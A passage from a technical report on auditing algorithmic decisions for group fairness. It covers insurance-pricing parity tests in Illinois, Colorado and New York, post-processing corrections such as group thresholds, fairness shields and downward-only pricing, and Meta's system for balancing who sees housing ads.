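Here xᵢ is row i of the table and rᵢ is its residual. The number hᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly row i pulls the fitted line towards itself. Rows with a high hᵢ therefore tend to have small residuals, and dividing by (1 − hᵢ)² compensates.

A simplified comparison of the 104 minority zip codes with the other 819, without any risk factors, shows that the usual standard error can be too small or too large. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.30 in the minority zip codes and 0.15 elsewhere, the usual standard error is 0.018 and the correct one is 0.030. If the standard deviation in the minority zip codes is 0.10 instead, the usual standard error is 0.015 and the correct one is 0.011.

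In the Illinois data, the corrected standard error ranged from 0.69 times the usual one, at Trumbull, to 1.78 times, at Economy Preferred. It differed by more than 15 per cent for 14 insurers. Because the correction lowers some standard errors and raises others, an auditor can't replace it by making every standard error a bit larger. The gaps were so large, though, that the correction changed none of the conclusions about parity.

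The corrected formula treats the profiles as a random sample from a larger population. This assumption suits an auditor who draws 2,000 customers from an insurer's books, but it fits the ProPublica data less well because every insurer has a quote for the same 923 zip codes. If those zip codes are the whole market of interest, the measured gap has no sampling error.

### Making the insurer show that the gap is small

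An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no gap and looks for evidence against it. With enough data, it will flag an insurer for a gap of $2. With too little, it can clear an insurer whose gap is $30. Huang and Hooker use equivalence testing instead, a method that Donald Schuirmann introduced in 1987 for showing that two drugs are equivalent. The starting assumption is that the gap Δ is at least as large as the tolerance margin δ:

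H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ, against H₁: |Δ| < δ.

The insurer bears the burden of proof because it passes only if the auditor can reject H₀. The auditor calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap and compares it with the range from −δ to δ. The insurer passes if the interval is entirely inside the range and fails if it is entirely outside. If the interval crosses either edge of the range, the verdict is insufficient information, and the auditor has to collect more data.

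Suppose the margin is $18.51. An insurer with an estimated gap of $2 and an interval from $1 to $3 passes, even though the gap is statistically significant. The verdict for a small insurer with an estimated gap of $30 and an interval from −$5 to $65 is "insufficient information", although a significance test would not detect a disparity.

The auditor can work out in advance how many quotes to collect. If a pilot of n₀ quotes estimates the gap with standard error s, then an insurer whose true gap is Δ has an 80 per cent chance of passing when the sample size is about

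n = n₀ s² (1.645 + 0.842)² / (δ − Δ)².

If 200 pilot quotes give a standard error of $6, the audit needs about 615 quotes when the true gap is $10 and about 7,070 when it is $16. An insurer whose true gap is close to the margin should therefore expect an audit to require many more quotes.

Huang and Hooker tested quotes from 34 insurers against two limits, and none met both. After allowing for risk, the average quote in minority zip codes had to be between 0.80 and 1.25 times the average elsewhere, a range borrowed from US employment law. The gap between the two averages also had to be no more than 5 per cent of the average premium, or $18.51.

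USAA Casualty had one of the smallest gaps. Its ratio was 1.095, with a confidence interval from about 1.08 to 1.11, so it clearly met the 0.80 rule. But its gap was $35, with an interval from about $30 to $40, well above $18.51. Every result depended on the 5 per cent margin alone, because any gap small enough to meet it also meets the 0.80 rule. Applying other margins to the published intervals gives very different results.

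| Verdict | 5 per cent margin | 10 per cent margin | 0.80 rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Insufficient information | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Fail | 34 | 31 | 9 |

Huang and Hooker write that none of the intervals comes near the upper limit of the 0.80 rule, but in their full results, nine intervals lie entirely above it and eight cross it.

The result depends so heavily on the margin that an auditor who chose it after seeing the data could determine the verdict. The paper's protocol therefore requires the auditor to fix the fairness criterion, the legitimate risk factors and the margins beforehand. The auditor should also collect the quotes within a short period, in case the insurer updates its model, and record the model version with each quote. The paper leaves open how large the margin should be and suggests that future work base it on the cost to consumers. Setting the margin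 too tight has risks, and the paper cites research in which firms that expected fairness requirements invested less in making their models accurate.

### Looking for a proxy

An insurer can charge minority customers more without using race, by using a variable that stands in for it. To test for this proxy discrimination, Huang and Hooker fit two regressions:

log P = μ + φW + γX + r

log P = μ′ + φ′W + κA + γ′X + r′.

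W is the suspected proxy and X stands for the other risk factors. The second regression adds the protected attribute A. If the coefficient on W shrinks, its value in the first regression included some of the effect of A. The US Federal Trade Commission used the same reasoning in 2007 to study insurance scores based on credit history.

Credit history or occupation would be natural choices for W, but the state's risk figure is the only rating variable in the public data. The Illinois audit therefore uses that figure both as a legitimate risk factor in the parity test and as a suspected proxy here. It flags an insurer if the shift in the coefficient is statistically significant and exceeds 10 per cent of φ, a threshold Huang and Hooker chose themselves.

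The usual significance test adds the variances of the two coefficients, as if they came from separate samples. Both regressions use the same quotes, so their errors largely cancel when one coefficient is subtracted from the other. In the same way, weighing a suitcase with and without a coat on one faulty scale can give an accurate weight for the coat. The correct variance includes a third term:

Var(φ̂ − φ̂′) = Var(φ̂) + Var(φ̂′) − 2 Cov(φ̂, φ̂′).

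At Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the coefficient fell by 12.5 per cent when the minority flag entered. The usual standard error was 0.0245, which put the shift 1.34 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.645 needed for significance. The corrected standard error was 0.0021, which put it 15.73 standard errors away. On average, the correction reduced the standard error by 92 per cent. The usual formula found no significant shift at any of the 34 insurers, and the corrected formula found one at all of them. Sixteen also exceeded the 10 per cent threshold. (The paper gives 17 in two places, but its full results list 16.)

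These flags add less to the parity results than they seem to. A standard result about omitted variables says that

φ̂ − φ̂′ = κ̂d,

where d is the coefficient on W when A is regressed on W and X. Since d depends only on the zip codes, it is the same for every insurer, and the published figures put it at about 0.092. The second regression is also identical to the parity regression, so κ is the same number as β. The size of the shift is therefore just the parity gap multiplied by 0.092.

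Dividing the shift by φ adds information, but it can make a smaller gap look worse than a larger one. At State Farm Mutual, the shift was about 0.020 and φ about 0.28, so the relative shift was 7.4 per cent. At USAA Casualty, the shift was only about 0.008, but φ was about 0.07, so the relative shift was 11.5 per cent. The test therefore flagged USAA Casualty, whose gap was $35 a year, but not State Farm Mutual, whose gap was $92. The number of flags also depends heavily on the threshold. The test would flag all 34 insurers at 5 per cent but only six at 12 per cent.

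The corrected formula, as Huang and Hooker print it, also mistakenly uses logged premiums where the corrected formula for parity uses residuals. Quoting premiums in cents instead of dollars would add 4.6 to every logged premium, which would leave both coefficients unchanged but alter the standard error of the shift. Huang and Hooker are right to include the covariance, but a figure such as 15.73 standard errors deserves less confidence than the shift itself.

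### What the risk figures leave out

According to Huang and Hooker, the insurance industry disputed ProPublica's analysis in 2017, arguing that the state's aggregate losses are an imperfect substitute for each insurer's own assessment of risk. This is a serious problem for the parity test. Suppose an insurer's expected claims are 25 per cent higher in minority zip codes, but the state's figure shows a difference of 11.6 per cent. If the insurer priced exactly in line with its claims, it would appear to overcharge those areas by about 12 per cent and would fail the test.

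The regressions partly support the objection. With φ at 0.07, a 10 per cent rise in the state's risk figure goes with only a 0.7 per cent rise in USAA Casualty's quotes. Even at State Farm Mutual, the rise is less than 3 per cent. One explanation is that the state's figure is a poor measure of the risks these insurers price, which would leave part of the real difference in risk in β. The figures are also old, covering losses from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes date from 2017. The errors would have to be much larger to explain Metropolitan's gap of 43 per cent.

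Using a single driver profile could instead make the audit understate disparities. The teacher always has excellent credit, so the quotes don't include what an insurer charges people with poor credit. If minority drivers have lower credit scores on average, an insurer that relies on those scores could have a larger racial disparity in what its real customers pay than in these quotes.

The zip-code data can't show whether neighbours of different races pay different prices. The regression weights each zip code equally, however many drivers live there. The 34 results are not independent, because some of the insurers belong to the same group. For example, the two State Farm companies have the same β to three decimal places.

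Huang and Hooker present the data as an illustration and draw no conclusions about discriminatory intent. US disparate-impact claims don't require proof of intent. A regulator could run a better test by obtaining actual customers' premiums, each insurer's own rating factors and estimates of customers' race.

### Testing rules in Colorado and New York

The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) provides the legal basis for such a test in Colorado. The act bans unfair discrimination in insurance based on race and other protected attributes, and lets the insurance commissioner write rules about external data and predictive models. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* set out a numerical test in 2023, but only for life insurers.

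Under the draft, a life insurer would estimate each customer's race and regress the premium per $1,000 of cover on it. The regression could also include policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. Testing would stop if the racial difference was not statistically significant. If it was significant and at least 5 per cent of the average premium, the insurer would have to run regressions with and without race to look for the variables responsible.

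At the first stage, an insurer with few minority customers could have a gap of 20 per cent and still avoid further testing, because its sample is too small for the gap to be statistically significant. At the second stage, the draft treats an external variable as unfairly discriminatory if its coefficient shows "any difference" when race enters the regression. Adding a variable to a regression almost always changes the other coefficients at least slightly, so nearly every external variable would fail. The second stage needs some threshold, even if it is as arbitrary as Huang and Hooker's 10 per cent.

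Colorado has not adopted the draft. The rule in force is the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), which has applied to car insurers since 15 October 2025. It covers models that use external data such as credit scores, locations, court records and readings from tracking devices. Insurers must keep a version-controlled inventory of their models, monitor them for drift, and take responsibility for those they buy from suppliers. The board or a board committee must oversee this work. Each year an officer must attest that the insurer complies, or the insurer must submit a plan for coming into compliance. Car insurers' first annual reports were due on 1 July 2026.

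The regulation also requires insurers to describe their tests for unfair discrimination, using methods "established by the Division", but the Division hasn't established any. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (October 2025), the Division excused life insurers from describing tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports, but said it would expect a description in later ones. The Division reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the new version also covers car and health insurers, and the waiver now lasts until the Division adopts testing rules for each type of insurance. A car insurer in Colorado must therefore have a system for detecting and correcting racial discrimination, but no official test defines how large a disparity is too large.

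The Division has been developing a testing rule and planned to request data from car insurers as part of that work. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025) commented on the planned request.

On 11 July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter about external data and AI in insurance underwriting and pricing. According to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024), the department expects insurers to analyse their systems for unfair and unlawful discrimination, show that the systems are actuarially valid, and maintain a framework for overseeing them.

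A version proposed in January 2024 listed several statistics that insurers could use, including the ratio between groups' outcomes. Huang and Hooker note that it let insurers choose whether to compare raw outcomes or adjust them for risk. In the Illinois data, the raw gap was 35.5 per cent, while the risk-adjusted gap averaged about 22 per cent across insurers.

Other states are considering rules too. Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI systems.

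### Fair estimates and unfair prices

Huang and Hooker test the quotes that customers receive, because a fair estimate of each customer's cost doesn't guarantee a fair price. An insurer may first predict claims and then choose the most profitable price, given how customers respond to it. British insurers' price walking was an example of this second step.

Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026), in *Learning Fair Demand Models*, analyse a seller who sets prices for two groups in this way. In their model, the number of customers in a group who buy at price p is a + bp, where a is the size of the market and b is negative. If serving each customer costs c, the profit is (p − c)(a + bp), and the best price is

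p* = c/2 − a/(2b).

The most profitable price is halfway between the cost and −a/b, the price at which nobody buys. Suppose an insurer's cost model predicts $400 for everyone, so it passes any test for disparities between groups. If nobody in group 0 would pay more than $600 and nobody in group 1 more than $640, the most profitable prices are $500 and $520. The profit calculation has created a $20 gap between the groups, which exceeds a margin of $18.51.

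The insurer could remove the price gap by charging everyone $510, but this would widen the difference in who is insured. If the two markets are the same size, 16.7 per cent of group 0 and 18.8 per cent of group 1 buy at the separate prices. At $510 the shares are 15.0 and 20.3 per cent, so the difference more than doubles. A regulator concerned with access to cover would want to test purchases as well as prices.

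Requiring the demand model to be equally accurate for both groups, a common approach in machine learning, can also backfire. The worse estimate already fits the data as closely as possible, so the seller can equalise the errors only by making the better estimate worse. Suppose the accurately estimated group has a = 100 and b = −1, and serving it costs nothing, so the best price is $50. Estimates of −0.8 and −1.2 for b add the same squared error, but the first leads to a price of $62.50 and the second to $41.67.

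These two outcomes are equally good under the accuracy rule, but not for customers. Consumer surplus, the total by which the product's value to customers exceeds what they pay, is 1,250 at the price of $50, 703 at the higher price and 1,701 at the lower one. If the seller picks between the two estimates at random, the average surplus is 1,202, so customers lose on balance. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that expected surplus falls in their model when a seller starts to equalise errors in this way.

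The paper also compares two ways for a seller to make prices or purchases more equal across groups. The seller can adjust the demand estimates, or keep the best estimates and constrain the prices afterwards. When the groups have similar market sizes and similar prices in the past data, adjusting the estimates does more for customers for a small move towards equal prices, but constraining the prices works better for a small move towards equal purchases.

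A case study of vaccination against tick-borne encephalitis compared groups that differed by income. Constraining prices to make vaccination rates more equal produced higher profit and consumer surplus than adjusting the demand estimates. Under the other fairness criteria, choosing between the two methods meant trading profit against consumer surplus.

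## Correcting group disparities after the model has decided

To close a gap between two groups' averages, an audit layer has to change decisions that were acceptable on their own, and somebody has to choose which ones to change. The methods below work on a finished model's outputs, so a firm can apply them to a model it bought and cannot retrain.

### A separate threshold for each group

Suppose a lender approves every applicant who scores at least 0.60, and five people apply from each group.

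| Group | Scores | Approved at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.40 | 4 of 5 |
| B | 0.85, 0.62, 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 | 2 of 5 |

The approval rates are 80 per cent for group A and 40 per cent for group B, so demographic parity fails by 0.4. Raising A's threshold to 0.70 and lowering B's to 0.55 gives each group three approvals. The A applicant who scored 0.65 loses a loan, and the B applicant who scored 0.55 gains one despite a lower score.

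The lender could also lower B's threshold to 0.45, which approves two more people, or raise A's to 0.80, which refuses two more and helps nobody. Demographic parity doesn't favour any of these solutions, so the choice depends on what else the lender tells the program to maximise.

Sometimes no single threshold gives the right rate. If group B had four applicants, the lender could approve 50 or 75 per cent of them but not 60. A program can still reach 60 per cent on average by choosing randomly between two thresholds, using the more generous one 40 per cent of the time. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, mixes thresholds in this way. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found that identical runs of the toolkit gave different results until the code fixed the random seed. To reproduce a decision, an auditor therefore needs the seed as well as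 the model.

### Choosing 0.644 per cent of taxpayers

Thresholds suit a lender that can approve as many people as it likes. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) tested thresholds on a decision with a fixed budget. Between 2010 and 2014, the US Internal Revenue Service audited an average of 0.644 per cent of taxpayers a year, or about 1,125,000 people. The paper used the results of 71,900 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which showed how much people underpaid at every level of income.

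Researchers trained a model to estimate each taxpayer's probability of understating tax by more than $200, then simulated an agency that audits the people with the highest estimates. They compared ten income bands of equal size. Only 3.5 per cent of the simulated audits found no substantial underpayment. But the audits were concentrated on lower-middle and middle incomes and missed the top fifth, although misreporting became more common as income rose. The researchers suggest that underpayment by people on high incomes is harder to predict, so fewer of them get estimated probabilities near 1.

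Using group-specific thresholds to correct for demographic parity and equal opportunity left the audit rates unchanged. In the band that starts at $26,000, for example, the audits caught 5.6 per cent of misreporters before and after each correction.

The likely reason is that changing the thresholds changes the flags only of borderline cases, which an agency with a small budget never audits. Suppose the model flags everyone above 0.50, and the correction changes this to 0.45 for one band and 0.55 for another. If the agency can only afford to audit people above 0.97, it won't audit anyone whose flag has changed. The researchers ranked people by multiplying the corrected flag, 0 or 1, by the original probability, so anyone who kept a flag also kept the same score.

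The correction for equalised odds changed the selection, but the paper is inconsistent about how. According to the text, the correction substantially increased the focus on low incomes, while the tables of error rates show audits only in the top band. Either way, the selection did not satisfy equalised odds.

Black and colleagues also built the fairness rules into training. The model trained for demographic parity flagged between 35 and 37 per cent of every band in its training data, as intended, but almost none of the people it ranked highest came from the top four bands. It would therefore have passed a test of its flags but failed a test of the list of audits. Revenue also fell, from $3.05 billion to $2.75 billion under demographic parity, $0.69 billion under equal opportunity and $0.53 billion under equalised odds.

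Constraining the list lost much less revenue. The researchers required each income band to receive at least as many audits as the band below it, and a program picked the best list that met this condition. Revenue fell by $50 million, and the share of audits that found nothing rose to 4.0 per cent. When a decision has a fixed budget, the audit layer should therefore test and correct the final selection.

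### Eight evaluations of one correction

Narla published a broader test of group thresholds in September 2026. It applies Fairlearn's correction to 21 combinations of task and model type, covering eight tasks with two or three model types each. "Disparity" here is the highest group's rate of positive predictions minus the lowest group's. The table shows the results for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, with demographic parity as the correction's target.

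| Task | Groups | Disparity before | Disparity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Race | 0.857 | 0.571 |
| Income | Race | 0.302 | 0.373 |
| Bar exam, race as an input | Race | 0.351 | 0.030 |
| Bar exam, race removed | Race | 0.342 | 0.014 |
| Consumer loans | Income band | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Agricultural loans | Business type | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Healthcare use | Race | 0.092 | 0.013 |
| School mathematics | Sex | 0.237 | 0.215 |

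Across all the models, the correction reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 combinations that started above 0.2 and increased it in 3 of the 4 that started below 0.05. Both bar exam tasks use the same data, so the study has seven independent data sources. The four low-disparity combinations come from only two of them.

The failures at high disparity seem to be mostly measurement problems. The reoffending test data included only one Native American defendant, so that group's rate could only be 0 or 100 per cent. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, 13 of the 14 combinations improved. The exception was a random forest, another method based on decision trees, which had almost memorised the records that the program used to choose the thresholds. Its disparity rose from 0.235 to 0.363 with those thresholds, but fell to 0.007 with thresholds chosen on fresh records.

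The agricultural result has a different cause. The data cover 15,845 loans backed by the US Small Business Administration, and the groups are types of business, such as partnerships and corporations. Before the correction, the model predicted default for about 2 per cent of each type. Afterwards it predicted default for 16 to 19 per cent, although only 5 per cent of the loans defaulted. A lender that refused every applicant predicted to default would refuse eight or nine times as many as before.

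Much of this increase may come from the correction's new objective rather than its fairness rule. The original model flagged a loan when its estimated risk passed a standard cut-off. The correction chose thresholds that maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on loans that default and its accuracy on loans that don't. When 5 per cent of loans default, this measure gives each default 19 times the weight of a repaid loan, so maximising it tends to flag many more applicants. Narla did not test the new objective without the fairness rule, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

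The starting disparity of 0.009 also looked small partly because the model flagged so few loans. If it flags 1.7 per cent of one group and 2.6 per cent of another, the difference is 0.009 but the ratio is 0.65. In the agricultural data, the correction raised the ratio of partnerships' rate to corporations' rate from 0.653 to 1.042, so it worked by that measure. Even the higher disparity of 0.031 is well within the 0.1 that Narla treats as broadly acceptable. An audit layer with that tolerance would have left the model alone, which was the better course. Narla recommends measuring the disparity before deciding whether to correct it, and continuing to check afterwards in case the model or its users change.

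### Corrections that only lower prices

A correction can change a price by any amount, whereas an approval decision can only be granted or refused. *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) examines what happens to individual customers when a firm replaces an ordinary pricing model with one trained for demographic parity. Ruf and Detyniecki, from the insurer AXA, worry that customers with large increases would leave for a competitor, and propose correcting prices only downwards.

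Suppose two customers in group 1 pay £540 and £500, and two in group 0 pay £480 and £440. The fair model would charge the two customers in each group £500 and £480. Ruf and Detyniecki's three versions start from the change from each customer's old price to the fair one, which here are −£40, −£20, +£20 and +£40.

| Method | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap in averages | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
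| Old prices | £540, £500 | £480, £440 | £60 | £0 |
| Fair prices | £500, £480 | £500, £480 | £0 | £0 |
| Cancel every increase | £500, £480 | £480, £440 | £30 | £60 |
| Lower all fair prices by the largest increase | £460, £440 | £460, £440 | £0 | £160 |
| Squeeze the changes into the range −£40 to £0 | £500, £470 | £470, £440 | £30 | £80 |

Cancelling the increases is the cheapest option, but it brings back half the gap. Lowering every fair price by £40 keeps the prices equal and costs the firm £160, or 8 per cent of its revenue. Compressing the price changes lets the firm limit the largest discount while ranking customers in the same order as the fair model's changes do, but it doesn't guarantee parity either.

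In all three versions, the company loses revenue. Ruf and Detyniecki also offer a budget-neutral alternative, which shifts the fair prices until their average matches the old one. Some customers then pay for others' discounts. In the example, the fair prices already bring in the same total as the old ones, and the two customers in group 0 pay an extra £60 between them. The method also doesn't stop a company from offering the discounts now and recovering the cost later through a general price rise.

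The researchers tested their methods on public data about incomes, crime rates and law students' grades, so they did not measure how many insurance customers would leave or join. Although discounts can't push a price above its cap, they can push the monthly average below a required minimum.

### Guaranteeing the final count

Group thresholds and fair prices work on average, but the results can still be unfair in a particular month. The fairness shield that Cano and colleagues designed for yes-or-no decisions guarantees the result for the people who actually apply. The idea comes from safety engineering, and Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), also uses shields to keep simulated cars from colliding.

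The designer fixes the number of decisions, T, and the largest permitted disparity, κ. Each person has a group g, a recommendation r from the model and a cost c for overriding it. A dynamic program, which works backwards from the last decision, then finds the cheapest policy. Let s be the record so far and v(s) the lowest expected cost of the overrides still to come. After the last decision,

v(s) = 0 if the disparity is at most κ, and ∞ otherwise.

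Before that,

v(s) = Σₓ θ(x) · min{ v(s, follow r), v(s, override r) + c },

where x = (g, r, c) describes the next person and θ(x) is the probability of that description. The infinite cost rules out any choice that could make a breach unavoidable.

For demographic parity, the program needs only the number of applicants and acceptances in each group, which is four counts, rather than the full history. The computation therefore grows roughly as T⁴ instead of exponentially, and a shield for 100 decisions took about a second to compute. If the estimate of θ is wrong, the shield may override more decisions than necessary, but the final disparity stays within κ.

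Suppose a training scheme has five applicants from each group and a threshold of 0.2. After deciding on four from each, it has accepted three from group A and one from group B. Group A's final acceptance rate can be 3/5 or 4/5, and group B's can be 1/5 or 2/5.

| Last A applicant | Last B applicant | Final rates | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Accept | 3/5 and 2/5 | 0.2 |
| Reject | Reject | 3/5 and 1/5 | 0.4 |
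| Accept | Accept | 4/5 and 2/5 | 0.4 |
| Accept | Reject | 4/5 and 1/5 | 0.6 |

Only one outcome meets the limit. The shield must reject A's last applicant and accept B's, whatever their merits.

Minimising the expected number of overrides can lead the shield to this position. If the model recommends accepting 70 per cent of A's applicants and 30 per cent of B's, each of the two forced decisions has a 70 per cent chance of contradicting the model, so the expected number of overrides is 1.4. The alternative was to accept B's fourth applicant, whom the model recommended rejecting. That would have required one override immediately, and a second only if the model then recommended accepting A's last applicant and rejecting B's, which has probability 0.49. The expected total would have been 1.49, so the shield followed the recommendation and left the correction to the last two applicants.

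The example depends on knowing the group sizes in advance. If both remaining applicants came from A, rejecting them would leave rates of 3/6 and 1/4, a disparity of 0.25, so a shield given only the total of ten would have had to intervene earlier. The shield's guarantee can also force strange decisions when one group is rare. If the first nine applicants all come from A, the tenth might be B's only applicant, which would make B's rate either 0 or 1. The shield must therefore have accepted at most one or at least eight of the nine.

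### Fair periods that add up to an unfair year

A regulator might check every quarter whether all decisions so far are fair, so Cano and colleagues also designed shields for repeated periods. The simplest, Static-Fair, restarts the same shield each period, but two periods that are each fair can be unfair when combined.

| Period | A accepted | B accepted | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 0 |
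| Second | 12 of 16 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0 |
| Both | 13 of 20 (65%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 0.30 |

Most of group A's applicants arrived when acceptance was easy, and most of group B's arrived when it was hard. Static-Fair guarantees fairness in the running total only if both groups have equal numbers of applicants in every period.

Static-BW avoids this by keeping each group's acceptance rate within a fixed band, such as 40 to 60 per cent. If a group's rate is within the band in every period, it is also within the band overall. For a band of that width, the guarantee requires at least five people from each group per period, because a smaller group may be unable to reach the band. A group of three, for example, can only have a rate of 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. When too few people from a group appear, the shield stops intervening and the guarantee lapses. The Dynamic shield computes a new policy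 at the start of each period using the whole history. It also needs enough people from both groups, and doesn't intervene unless they are certain to appear.

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on data about income, reoffending, bank marketing and credit. In runs of a single period of 100 decisions, unshielded models broke the demographic parity limit in 44 per cent of cases, and shielded ones never did. The next table covers runs of ten periods of 50 decisions each, again for demographic parity. Its accuracy losses are for a threshold of 0.1 and vary by dataset.

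| Shield | Condition for the guarantee held | Limit met | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | 0% | 95.7% | 2.0–8.5% |
| Static-BW | 43.8% | 83.1% | 6.0–11.9% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 0.5–2.1% |

Static-Fair usually worked without its guarantee, but an auditor should not report 95.7 per cent in simulation as a proof.

Equal opportunity was much harder to enforce. In the single-period tests, the shields always met the limit, but on the German credit data they reduced accuracy by 52 to 60 per cent. One difficulty is that the shield must decide before anyone knows the true outcome.

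### Random overrides

The energy shields that Cano and colleagues published in May 2026 override decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the running average gets further from a chosen point. This spreads corrections along the sequence instead of concentrating them on whoever arrives last.

In the two-advertiser example, suppose the model chooses company A 65 per cent of the time when its share should be 50 per cent. In the long run, the shield must overturn (0.65 − 0.50)/0.65, or 23 per cent, of the decisions that favour A, which is 15 per cent of all decisions. It must still overturn decisions for A with 23 per cent probability when A's share is exactly 50 per cent, because if it stopped intervening then, A's share would settle above 50 per cent.

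The average converges to the target with certainty, but the short-term guarantee holds only with high probability. For a target of 0.5 and a permitted range of 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of being outside the range after t decisions is at most

2 exp(−t/3200).

This formula gives no useful information until t exceeds about 2,200, and the bound falls to 5 per cent only after about 11,800 decisions. The true risk is usually far lower, so the researchers calculate it exactly for the early decisions and use the formula only for later ones.

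A comparison of energy shields with the earlier Static-Fair and Dynamic designs covered 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and training method, with 500 people in each run. The final disparity averaged 0.026 with energy shields, 0.036 with Static-Fair and 0.072 with Dynamic. Energy shields made 24.7 overrides per run, about the same as Static-Fair, while Dynamic made only 5.9. The comparison favours energy shields on disparity because their long-run target was 0.075, whereas the others had a limit of 0.15. If the law requires only the 0.15 limit, Dynamic met it with about a quarter as many overrides.

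### When the correction may itself be unlawful

Group thresholds treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, which many discrimination laws forbid. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better. The court held that the city needed a strong basis in evidence that keeping the results would have exposed it to liability for disparate impact. A gap between groups in an audit log is unlikely to meet that standard. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 against an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums.

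This objection applies especially to fairness shields. In the training scheme, even if A's last applicant were the best of the ten, the shield would still reject them for belonging to A. Basing the penalty for an override on the model's confidence would help earlier in the sequence, but no finite penalty can change a forced decision.

One reply is that a single threshold isn't always neutral. Suppose that among borrowers who score 0.60, 70 per cent of group B repay but only 60 per cent of group A. The model underrates group B, so a lower threshold for B would treat equal risks equally. An auditor can test this by comparing the groups' repayment rates at each score. If the rates match, this defence fails, because a lower threshold would favour borrowers in B over equally risky borrowers in A. Even if the evidence supports the defence, the law may forbid different thresholds outright.

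The law doesn't restrict every grouping. The tax study grouped people by income, the agricultural study grouped businesses by type, and a platform can balance two advertisers without knowing its users' race. That a correction can work technically in these cases doesn't mean a lender could lawfully do the same with race.

Another reply is to use the protected attribute to find the disparity, then change the model in a way that applies to everyone. Black and colleagues give a good example, although their groups were income bands. When they trained the model to predict the amount of unpaid tax instead of the probability of underpayment, audits shifted towards people with high incomes without any group thresholds. Revenue rose from about $3 billion to $10.2 billion, but the cost of the audits rose from $80 million to $500 million, and the share that found nothing rose to between 20 and 23 per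 cent. With a fixed budget of $125 million, auditing the people with the largest predicted amounts raised less than the original model did. This kind of change avoids treating people differently by group, but unlike a shield, it can't guarantee a particular level of disparity.

Downward-only pricing weakens the objection because nobody pays more than before, but it doesn't remove the objection, since a customer who misses a discount because of race or sex still pays more than an otherwise identical customer. The firm would be safer if the fair model didn't use the protected attribute as an input when setting prices. A firm may also have a legal agreement that requires a correction, as Meta did for its delivery of housing adverts.

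## Meta's housing adverts: a compliance target checked by an outside reviewer

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over its delivery of housing adverts, and filed a settlement the same day. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms used information related to sex and race to predict which adverts would interest which users, and that as a result the people who saw a housing advert differed by sex and race from the people the advertiser had asked to reach.

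The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a system to reduce that difference, report on the system every four months, and pay for an outside reviewer. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. The settlement would have lapsed at the end of 2022 unless the two sides agreed on numerical targets. They announced the targets in January 2023, which extended court oversight to 27 June 2026.

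### Changing the bids during delivery

Whenever Meta has space to show a user an advert, it holds an auction among the adverts that could fill the space. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta chooses the bids for them.

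Suppose a landlord bids $5 for an advert with a quality score of 0.02, and Meta predicts that 2 per cent of women and 1 per cent of men will click on it. The advert's total value is 0.12 for a woman and 0.07 for a man. If the best competing advert always has a total value of 0.10, only women will see the landlord's advert, even though the landlord asked to reach both sexes. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect who sees an advert even when advertisers can't target by sex, age or zip code.

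Meta's remedy, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), multiplies the bid. With a multiplier of 1.8 for men, the landlord's advert has a value of 0.11 in the auction to reach a man, and it wins.

Delivery starts normally. After enough people have seen the advert, the VRS counts its impressions (the times it was shown) by sex and estimated race, and compares the breakdown with that of the eligible audience. A machine-learning model then chooses whether to raise or lower the bid for each new user. Meta trained the model to predict which change would bring the audience closer to the target. The model receives the latest measurements and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. The VRS repeats the count throughout the campaign. Advertisers don't see the adjustments.

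The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one advert of any kind on Meta in the previous 30 days. Each user is weighted by the number of adverts they saw. The settlement bases these weights on "any ads", but the reviewer's first report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), describes them as the number of housing adverts each user saw. The two versions could give different baselines if, for example, women see more housing adverts than men but about as many adverts overall.

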